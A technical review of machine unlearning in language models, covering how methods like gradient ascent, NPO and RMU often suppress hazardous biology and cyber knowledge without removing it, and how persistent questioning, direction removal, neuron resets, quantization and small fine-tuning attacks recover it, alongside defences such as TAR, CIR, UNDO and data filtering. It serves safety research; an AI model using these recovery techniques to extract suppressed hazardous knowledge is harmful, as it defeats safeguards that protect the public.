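Dangerous knowledge can survive a repair, much as a backdoor can. Unlearning should make a model lose chosen knowledge (the forget set) and keep the rest (the retain set). It may remove the chosen knowledge from the weights, or leave it there and only prevent the model from giving it in answers. The model would fail an exam on the subject in either case, so researchers have to distinguish the two by asking in other ways or by examining the model's internals. The next section covers how quickly further training brings the knowledge back.

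### Three ways to train a model to forget

Ordinary training raises the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives to the correct text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set $D_f$, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This quantity has no lower limit. It is −0.7 when the probability is one half, −6.9 at one in a thousand and −13.8 at one in a million. Training therefore keeps lowering it long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which can wreck the model's other abilities. A variant called GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

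Negative preference optimization (NPO) penalises each answer in the forget set according to how probable the model finds it relative to a reference model, normally a copy saved before unlearning. The penalty levels off once the answer has become much less likely than it was, which makes NPO more stable than gradient ascent. SimNPO is a simplified version, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers.

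RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, targets activations instead of answers. The trainer picks a random direction $u$ at the start and keeps it throughout. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ is the same activation in the original model, RMU minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

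where $D_r$ is the retain set, $c$ is a large number and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the terms. The first term replaces the model's activations on hazardous text with one large, meaningless vector. The second keeps its activations on harmless text as they were.

None of these losses measures whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Gradient ascent and NPO reward a low output probability for the text to be forgotten, and RMU rewards scrambled activations in the middle layers, so a model can satisfy any of them by suppressing the knowledge without removing it.

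### What a low WMDP score can mean

The usual test for dangerous knowledge is WMDP, a benchmark of four-option questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity released with RMU in 2024. Researchers train the model to forget a separate collection of texts and then give it the questions. They want the score to fall towards 25%, the expected score from guessing, while scores on general exams such as MMLU hold up. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, scores 73.2% on the biology questions. A version unlearned with RMU scores about 28% and still gets 62.5% on MMLU.

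A score near 25% could mean that the model doesn't know the answers, that it knows them but can't pick the right letter, or that it is broken. A GradDiff version of the same Llama scored 26.4% on the biology questions and 24.9% on MMLU, so it had lost far more than biology. An NPO version kept 54.6% on MMLU but wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt.

### Asking the question differently

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a persistent questioner could get forgotten facts out of a model. Microsoft Research presented the work to a wider public in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on November 30, 2026. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, used TOFU, a dataset of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors are fictional, a model can know about them only from the researchers' training.

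They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on all 200 authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Four change the model's weights, and the other two, SPUL and ICUL, add material to the prompt instead. The forget score in the table shows how closely the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors resembles that of a model trained only on the other authors, with 1 as the best result. The leak rates are for the smallest forget set, which covers two authors and 40 questions.

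| Method | Forget score, 2 authors | Forget score, 20 authors | Leak rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |

For the leak rates, a second language model wrote questions in eight styles, such as role play, false claims of authority and multiple choice, and reworded the ones that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak. SimNPO had an almost perfect forget score but still leaked on three-quarters of the attempts.

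The models often leaked even without clever attacks. In the "direct" style, which does little more than ask the model for the full answer from its training data, the four methods leaked 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Multiple-choice questions, the format WMDP uses, had the lowest leak rates for every method, at 45% to 70%. The forget score compares the statistical profiles of two models, and evidently a model can match the profile while its replies still contain the facts.

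The leak rates are probably too high, though. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the scoring model had misjudged three of them. In one, the SimNPO version said that an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the scoring model gave the reply 0.739 and counted it as a leak. A model never trained on these authors might also have a substantial leak rate, and the experiment has no such control. The paper's main example has the same weakness, because SimNPO "recovers" the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the surname.

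Other leaks can't be guesses. The AltPO version generated the statement that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, in the exact words of the training data, and the NPO version reproduced a whole sentence about how his parents' work had shaped the prose of another author, Nikolai Abilov. So the facts survived in at least some cases, but it isn't known how many.

Plain questions translated into seven other languages produced leaks in 33 of 1,116 replies, or 2.95%. German had the highest rate, at 10%, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. These low rates may not reflect unlearning, because Gupta and colleagues measured leaks by word overlap and did not compare the results with those from the model before unlearning. A small model that learned about the authors in English may never have been able to discuss them in Hindi.

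### Inside 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap applied the neuron-by-neuron comparison from the previous section to models that other researchers had published after unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge. The detailed figures here come from an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

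The study tested 23 models on 1,987 questions. When the models picked a letter from A to D, which is the usual method, some did little better than guessing. The researchers also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

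This result alone doesn't prove that hazardous knowledge survived, because general knowledge of computing, which unlearning is supposed to preserve, may be enough to make the right answer seem most likely. Stronger evidence comes from changing the models and seeing what returns. Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms.

One works like a backdoor, in which text about cybersecurity triggers a planted disruption of the model's own computation. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test were of this kind. Two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one shared direction. When the researchers removed that direction, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

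The other mechanism suppresses the answer near the output. It appeared in models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to resist tampering). In these models, the right answer seems to form about halfway through the layers and stops being the top candidate only near the end. Unlearning had made a group of neurons, which respond to all text, 3 to 50 times as active as before, and hundreds of times as active with TAR. This is roughly what one would expect from the loss functions of gradient ascent and NPO, which target only a low probability at the output. Interfering with the last steps is probably the easiest way to achieve that.

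In several of the models, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again after the researchers returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. For 15 of the 18 facts tried in the companion study, Shone and Dunlap had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each fact. The few dozen restored neurons are therefore unlikely to hold the answers, and more likely to have been blocking them.

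The companion study also suggests how a model behaves when it really cannot access a fact. With the neurons for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* disabled, the model gave a coherent but wrong answer, naming Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez.

### Clearing the noise from RMU

An RMU model often responds to a hazardous question with fragments or blank lines. In 2024, researchers traced this behavior in Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, to the layer where RMU had been applied. On hazardous text, activations grew sharply at that layer because the model added a large vector in a fixed direction to the residual stream, which obscured everything else in the stream.

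A two-dimensional case shows why such flooding is reversible. Suppose the useful activation is $(3, 4)$ and the flood adds 100 to the first coordinate, giving $(103, 4)$. The first coordinate now makes up almost all of the input to later layers. Setting it to zero gives $(0, 4)$, which loses the 3 but keeps the 4. With thousands of coordinates, removing one direction usually discards very little of the useful activation.

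When the researchers removed the flooding direction from Zephyr, the model wrote coherent text again. It regained about 71% of its lost score on the biology questions and about 45% on cybersecurity. People often cite this as proof that RMU is shallow, which is fair for biology but less so for cybersecurity, where more than half of the loss remained. On a question about drug resistance in influenza, the repaired model answered fluently but incorrectly. The knowledge that did not return may have been removed, or a second mechanism that this intervention didn't affect may have been hiding it.

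Another researcher repeated the test in 2026 on six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, using the biology questions. The original model scored 73.2%.

| Method | After unlearning | Best score after removing a direction | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| IDK-AP, which teaches the model to say it doesn't know | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |
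| GradDiff | 26.4% | no confirmed gain | – |
| NPO-ILU, a variant of NPO | 27.2% | no confirmed gain | – |

Removing random directions made no significant difference, so the gains came from removing the particular direction. But a higher score did not always mean recovered knowledge. The researcher read the models' written explanations for answers that had changed, and the reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. Even for questions these models had answered correctly all along, the reasoning supported the answer in only 60% to 63% of cases, so some of the poor reasoning came from general damage that unlearning had done to the models. The NPO model gained the most but still wrote gibberish, which makes its 64% hard to interpret.

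For the ILU-RMU version, the same experiment ruled out the simpler explanation that the unlearned model was just refusing to answer, as a chatbot does after ordinary safety training. Removing the refusal direction cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but its biology score did not improve.

### Networks small enough to read

In a large model, researchers can only infer what the weights contain. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks with just two layers, in which each piece of knowledge is visible. They trained each network to recognise whether a list of true-or-false inputs satisfies a formula such as

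$$(a \wedge b \wedge c \wedge d) \vee (e \wedge f \wedge g \wedge h) \vee \dots$$

The formula is true if all the inputs in any one bracket are true. Each bracket, or clause, stands for one concept. After training, a researcher can read the clauses off the first layer's weights. The team then used three methods to make the networks unlearn a clause.

- Gradient ascent increased the network's error on examples of the clause.
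- The task vector method first trained a copy to be better at the clause, with weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$, and then moved the original weights $\theta$ the opposite way, to $\theta - \lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta)$.
- Distillation trained a new network to imitate the old one, using only examples without the clause.

They tuned each method so that the network stopped recognising the clause but still recognised the others. Then they compared the weights for the forgotten clause before and after unlearning, using cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of weights point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

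| Method | Neurons that detect the clause | Neurons that suppress false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Task vector | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Distillation | 1.013 | 0.989 |

Gradient ascent and task vectors left the pattern for the supposedly erased clause almost unchanged. A neuron with a threshold shows how this can happen. Suppose it has a weight of 1 for each of the four inputs in a clause and becomes active when their sum passes 3.5. If unlearning lowers each weight to 0.85, the sum for a satisfied clause falls from 4 to 3.4 and the neuron stays inactive. The network no longer recognises the clause, but the cosine distance between the old and new weights is exactly zero, and anyone can still read the clause in the weights.

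Distillation did replace the pattern, but it did so by training a new network that was never trained on the clause, which is closer to retraining from scratch than to editing. The networks are also tiny, and Kodama and colleagues leave open whether the findings apply to larger models. They do show that gradient ascent can completely suppress a concept without removing it.

### Rounding the weights

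If unlearning moves the weights only slightly, rounding could undo it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model takes up less memory, and people routinely use it to run large models on cheap hardware. With four bits per weight there are 16 possible values, for instance from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. If a weight was 0.32 before unlearning and 0.34 afterwards, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. A change from 0.34 to 0.36 would survive because 0.36 rounds to 0.4, but many small changes would be lost.

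"Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization" (Zhiwei Zhang and others), which Kodama and colleagues cite, reports that quantizing a model can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Quantization stores the model's weights at lower precision and requires no retraining, so someone who only wanted the model to fit on a laptop could bring the knowledge back by accident.

### Is hiding enough if the developer keeps the weights?

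A developer could reply that none of this matters for a model that people use through a website, because they can't remove a direction or reset a neuron there. Several of these experiments also relied on a copy of the model from before unlearning, and anyone with that copy has no need to recover knowledge from the unlearned one. The experiments give good evidence about where the knowledge is but don't show much about how easily a stranger could get it.

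Hidden knowledge does no harm if nobody can get it out of the model. But Gupta and colleagues used only prompts, which any user can send, and the model leaked nearly as often as it had before unlearning. They tested one small model on 40 harmless questions with an unreliable scorer, so we can't use their results to estimate a leak rate for a commercial system with filters and account bans. Still, their results are reason enough that developers should have to show that hidden knowledge stays hidden under persistent questioning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that no standard test reliably distinguishes suppression from real forgetting.

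Unlearning can also weaken existing safeguards. In the 2026 replication, the original Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 98% of harmful prompts, and the IDK-AP version refused none. That version still scored about 35% on the biology questions, so it lost its refusals without completely forgetting the biology. RMU also lowered the refusal rate.

Weights can change even if they stay private. A developer may quantize the model to serve it more cheaply, train it further for the next release, or let customers fine-tune their own versions on its servers. Each of these could bring hidden knowledge back, so the test has to cover the version that people use. If the developer later publishes the weights, or someone steals them, whoever gets them also gets the hidden knowledge. Leaving the dangerous text out of the training data avoids this, because the model then contains much less dangerous knowledge to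 begin with.

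## How much further training brings removed knowledge back?

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further. In a relearning attack, a tester trains an unlearned model a little more and checks whether the removed knowledge returns. The result is easy to misread because the extra training can also teach the model that knowledge anew. A model trained on the answers to a quiz will pass the quiz even if its weights held none of the answers before.

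### Testing facts that the training left out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell recovery from teaching. They start with a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should give no clue to which date the model originally learned. Formally, the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ share no information:

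$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they estimate it with a test in three steps.

1. They choose facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another, and they unlearn all of them.
2. They retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, as 628 multiple-choice questions.
3. They test it on the other 157 questions, which played no part in the retraining.

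A higher score on those 157 questions shows that the answers came from the weights only if the retraining itself doesn't help the model guess. To check this, Deeb and Roger made up names with random years of birth and retrained a model on some of them. The model had never seen any of the names before, and its best score on those left out of the retraining was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

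The main results use a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts that Llama 3 8B learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested: GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers. This slightly overstates recovery because the scores include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, which is about 80% of the original margin over guessing. Retraining still brought back most of the removed dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy to 25% on material the model should have kept.

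Facts added by fine-tuning were harder to recover. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays and then unlearned them using GradDiff or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was under 35% with either method. Tests on TOFU, whose facts also come from fine-tuning, may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from the original training.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal either. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some of the facts might not recover the rest. The test also works better for facts than for skills, since it is hard to divide an ability such as programming into pieces that can't be inferred from one another.

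Łucki, Wei and colleagues showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) how little training an attacker might need. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr on ten examples from the retain set and measured accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Method | After unlearning | After training on 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|
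| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| DPO, ordinary safety training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples unrelated, which is slightly too strong because the retain set covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology. But ten short texts could not have taught the RMU model the roughly 400 additional answers it got right. Further training also reversed RMU more completely than DPO, which only trains a model to refuse, so it is hard to argue that RMU had removed more knowledge.

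Later papers still compare their results with these two. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey covering work up to mid-2026, found no method in the families it reviewed that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. Since 2024, though, researchers have better explained why so little training restores removed knowledge, and a few defences now resist further training much better than RMU did.

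### Why harmless text can restore dangerous knowledge

Removed knowledge can return after training on text that doesn't contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. The usual explanation was that text restores more when its topic is closer to the removed knowledge. In a benchmark called BLUR, text about Harry Potter restored more of the removed facts about the books than text about magic in general did, and filler text restored the least.

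Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set meant more training steps. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the best result from any point in training, most of the difference disappeared. "Lorem ipsum"-style filler then restored about as much of the Harry Potter material as text about the characters did.

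They suspected that sentence structure mattered more and tested this on ten of TOFU's invented authors. The removed facts were the authors' full names, which the model had learned from questions such as who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One set of training text asked other questions about the same authors, and even included their names. The other asked for the full names of different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are, they used

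$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The questions about different authors averaged 0.45 on this scale and the questions about the same authors 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the text about the same authors restored no names, even with many steps of further training. The text about different authors restored them after a few.

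Yoon and colleagues conclude that shared structure is the main driver of benign relearning. Their experiment doesn't quite isolate structure, because the more effective text also requires the same kind of answer, a full name. Perhaps unlearning had mainly taught the model not to answer questions about names. But they also found that rewording the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning suppressed the recovery, as their explanation predicts.

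Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the cause in the model's activations. A few directions, the dominant components, account for most of the variation in activations from one text to another, and a long tail of minor components accounts for the rest. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and further training often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change along minor components. According to the paper's theory, the share reversed after $T$ steps is roughly

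$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$ and $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose that an attack has run long enough to reverse 95% of the change along one component. For another component with a hundredth of the variance, the formula gives only 3%, and reaching 95% would take 100 times as many steps. The derivation treats training as approximately linear and assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant components as the forget set.

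Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, give an example of what such shared directions might represent. By their measure, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the fact about France. A model can become less likely to answer "Paris" because its representation of "capital" has been damaged, and training on any text that mentions capitals would then repair it. This would also explain why sentence structure matters, since many texts share similar structures.

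### Unlearning in a way that lasts

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to make a model forget at its current weights and at all nearby ones. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, applied it to unlearning by minimising

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho}\; \ell_f(\theta + \delta) \;+\; \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

where $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten, $\ell_r$ is low when it has kept its other knowledge, and $\delta$ is the small change to the weights that does most to undo the forgetting.

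TAR (tampering attack resistance) replaces that small change with a simulated attack. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned copies of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and adjusted the original weights so that the fine-tuning would achieve less. This is close to the reverse of Editable Training, because the aim is for a few steps of training to fail. The choice of loss function was crucial. When TAR tried to raise the attacker's error, the model learned to make the error explode in the first few steps, but the attack then recovered. Rewarding the model for being uncertain worked throughout the attack.

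Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) avoids damaging shared directions. Before each unlearning update, Sondej and Yang remove the most common directions from the activations and gradients that produce it, so that the update targets what is specific to the fact. They pair this with a loss called MLP breaking, which pushes each MLP block's output away from its original value. Xiao and colleagues later introduced MCU, which also removes dominant components from the activations before calculating the loss.

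The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The models and attacks differ between papers, so the rows are comparable only within each model.

| Model and further training | Method | Original model | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, 60 forget-set examples | NPO | about 64% | 26% | 63% |
| | NPO with SAM | about 64% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, average of 26 attacks | RMU | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
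| | TAR | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other facts on the same subject | MLP breaking | 64.0% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| | MLP breaking with CIR | 64.0% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| | MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

SAM mostly delayed the return of removed knowledge. After further training on 20 examples instead of 60, its accuracy rose only to 30%, compared with 43% for plain NPO. When Xiao and colleagues retested SAM, the improvements were inconsistent and often came with losses in other abilities.

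TAR did far better on average, but an attacker needs only one attack that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR resisted some attacks less well, including fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. TAR also weakened the model's general knowledge, lowering accuracy on exam questions outside biology from 67.3% to 54.7%. It helped less when used to protect refusals. After fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Shone and Dunlap later found that a TAR model suppresses answers near its output, which suggests that the method makes knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

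CIR has the best results in the table and barely affected general knowledge. With MCU added, the biology score after the attack was close to chance, while the MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. On cybersecurity, the attack still raised accuracy to 37.2% with CIR and 31.6% with both methods. Part of that rise may not be recovered knowledge, because some models had probably learned to pick long answers. Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the cybersecurity questions where an attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the rest.

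Sondej and Yang report that CIR lowered biology accuracy after an attack 80 times as much as the best rival. This is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy can fall only about 40 points before it reaches guessing, so the rival must have lowered it by half a point or less. A bigger concern is that they worked with 144 biology questions and 203 on cybersecurity, and removing a whole dangerous field would require listing far more facts.

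### Copying the behaviour into damaged weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether any method that works on a model's outputs could be enough to remove knowledge. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable, which is the best result unlearning can achieve when judged by outputs alone.

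They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the oracle. When all three then trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the oracle and the third model learned it slowly, at about the same rate. The same thing happened with multiplication and division. Since the models' outputs matched before this further training, the difference in speed must come from their weights.

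Imitation from random weights therefore gives durable unlearning, but it means training a whole new model. UNDO is a cheaper compromise. It first unlearns the material by an ordinary method, then partly resets the weights with

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, and finally trains the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.212, so most of the original value is gone. A larger $\alpha$ made the unlearning more durable and the repair more expensive. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

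These results come from models with about 100 million weights, in which the unwanted language made up half the training text. On Gemma 2 2B and WMDP, UNDO also slowed relearning, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88 points and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little repair training, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. That may be right, but a method that needs most of the compute of retraining to work well doesn't save much. UNDO makes most sense for developers who already plan to distil a large model into a smaller one and can unlearn the material first.

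### How the choice of attack changes the result

Any defence looks strong against a weak attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the attacker's data and training settings and found that some settings recovered nothing from any model while others ruined every model, so neither kind can be used to measure durability. Some models also looked safe when the attacker had only retain-set text, but most of the removed content came back when the attacker had forget-set text too.

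The same effect appears between papers. Łucki and colleagues raised RMU's biology accuracy to 62.4% with five forget-set examples. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, used ten examples on the same base model and reached only 48.4%. A new defence compared with the second figure would face an easier test. Deeb and Roger likewise found that RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, failed once they searched more widely for good settings.

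*TamperBench* (2026) applies a common set of attacks to many models and concludes that current defences added after the original training are "largely unsuccessful" under systematic testing. Its attacks cover safety training in general as well as unlearning, so this result doesn't show how well CIR would resist them.

A rise in score can also overstate how much removed knowledge has come back. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked a version of Zephyr that gradient ascent had broken. The further training repaired the model as a whole, raising its general accuracy from 26.3% to 54.5%, so the 16.5-point rise in its score on the removed material is not by itself evidence of recovered knowledge. A tester therefore has to track general ability alongside the removed subject, and run the same attack on a model that never had the knowledge.

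### Durability as a cost

A finding that ten examples brought removed knowledge back means little without knowing how many examples a model that never had the knowledge would need. Models can learn single facts very quickly. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), a model typically needed fewer than four training steps to learn a fact it had never seen. Earlier learning saved it about 0.7 of a step, or 18%. If an unlearned model recovered such a fact in four steps, that would not be evidence that the fact had survived.

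A ratio takes care of this:

$$D = \frac{\text{training that the unlearned model needs to reach a given score}}{\text{training that a never-taught model needs to reach the same score}}$$

Training can be measured in examples, steps, tokens or computing power, as long as the numerator and denominator use the same unit and both models train on the same material. A $D$ close to 1 means the old knowledge gives the attacker almost no head start, while a $D$ close to 0 means nearly all of that knowledge was still in the model.

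*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) compares models that had a chess skill removed with models that were never taught it. Before both were taught the skill, they gave legal moves the same total probability, so they appeared equally ignorant of it. The never-taught models then needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as the models that had lost it, which puts $D$ between 0.05 and 0.2. If a never-taught model needed 100 million tokens, a model that had once had the skill would need 5 to 20 million.

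Another test in the paper follows Deeb and Roger's logic by leaving out the relevant examples, in this case positions in which the king was in check. Within 12 steps of resumed training, models unlearned by gradient ascent reached 0.81 to 0.91 on a measure of king safety, while the scores of never-taught models changed by less than 0.03.

The ratio $D$ depends on what the model has to relearn. For part of a notation for chemical structures, never-taught models needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens as models that had it removed, so $D$ was between about 0.09 and 0.25. For grammatical agreement in ordinary English, $D$ ranged from 0.37 to 1.25, so some models needed at least as many tokens as a never-taught model, even though they were still better at the skill than a never-taught model after the removal.

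A single accuracy figure depends on when the tester stops training, so it is safer to report the whole curve. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Qwen3-8B on 100 biology examples. After 25 steps, accuracy was 44.5% with the paper's new method and 61.0% with gradient ascent. By step 100 the figures were 58.4% and 64.5%, so most of the new method's advantage had gone. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also plots the curve of a model that never saw the forget set, for comparison with the unlearned models. One version of NPO stayed close to that curve throughout.

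A ratio of 1 is the most a developer can expect from unlearning, because an attacker who has the hazardous text can always teach it to the model again. The protection this gives depends on the absolute amount of training the attacker needs. If the material takes a few hours to teach on rented hardware, even perfect removal will delay a determined attacker by only a few hours, unless the text itself is hard to find.

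## Can a model be built so that knowledge can be removed later?

Researchers judge other kinds of removal against data filtering, which leaves dangerous text out of the training data so that the model never learns it. But the developer has to choose what to filter before training starts. Removing something else later, or restoring virology knowledge for a vaccine laboratory, means training another model. Several groups have tried to avoid this by keeping one kind of knowledge in its own set of weights, or outside the weights, so that the developer can delete it later.

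### What data filtering achieves

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first searches for terms that a language model had extracted from hazardous biology papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. A small classifier can then select which flagged documents to discard. For most of the training data, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

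The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one outside biology. On WMDP's biology questions, the filtered models scored at chance when they had to rate the text of each answer instead of picking a letter. They still resisted relearning the filtered knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores.

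O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than the computing power, and note that WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the prompt included a paper's abstract, the filtered models did well on questions about its contents. Adding circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles activations on hazardous topics, prevented this. No combination of safeguards worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

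Filtering whole documents is crude, because an otherwise harmless page can contain a few sentences that teach the unwanted subject. GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their classifier marks medical tokens, and training either ignores the errors on those tokens or replaces the tokens with a placeholder.

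The researchers measured the effect by calculating how little training an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as a filtered one. At their largest model size, 1.8 billion weights, it would need about a thirtieth of the usual computing power to match the model trained with document filtering, and less than a 7,000th to match the one trained with placeholders. The placeholder model also needed 13 times as much medical text as an RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered one. After the same refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, which eases the worry that a model has to know a subject before it can learn to avoid it.

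### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, limits which weights a text can change. In its simplest form, the update for a group of weights $\theta_g$ is

$$\theta_g \leftarrow \theta_g - \eta\, m_g(x)\,\nabla_{\theta_g} L(x)$$

where $L(x)$ is the model's error on text $x$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $m_g(x)$ is 1 if the text may change the group and 0 if it may not. If virology text can change only one group, deleting that group after training should remove what the model learned from virology text.

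The first results were mixed. In a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on general text and tried to restore the virology with two examples. After this, loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text. The neurons held something specific to virology, but deleting them also did considerable damage to the model's predictions on general text, which had to be repaired.

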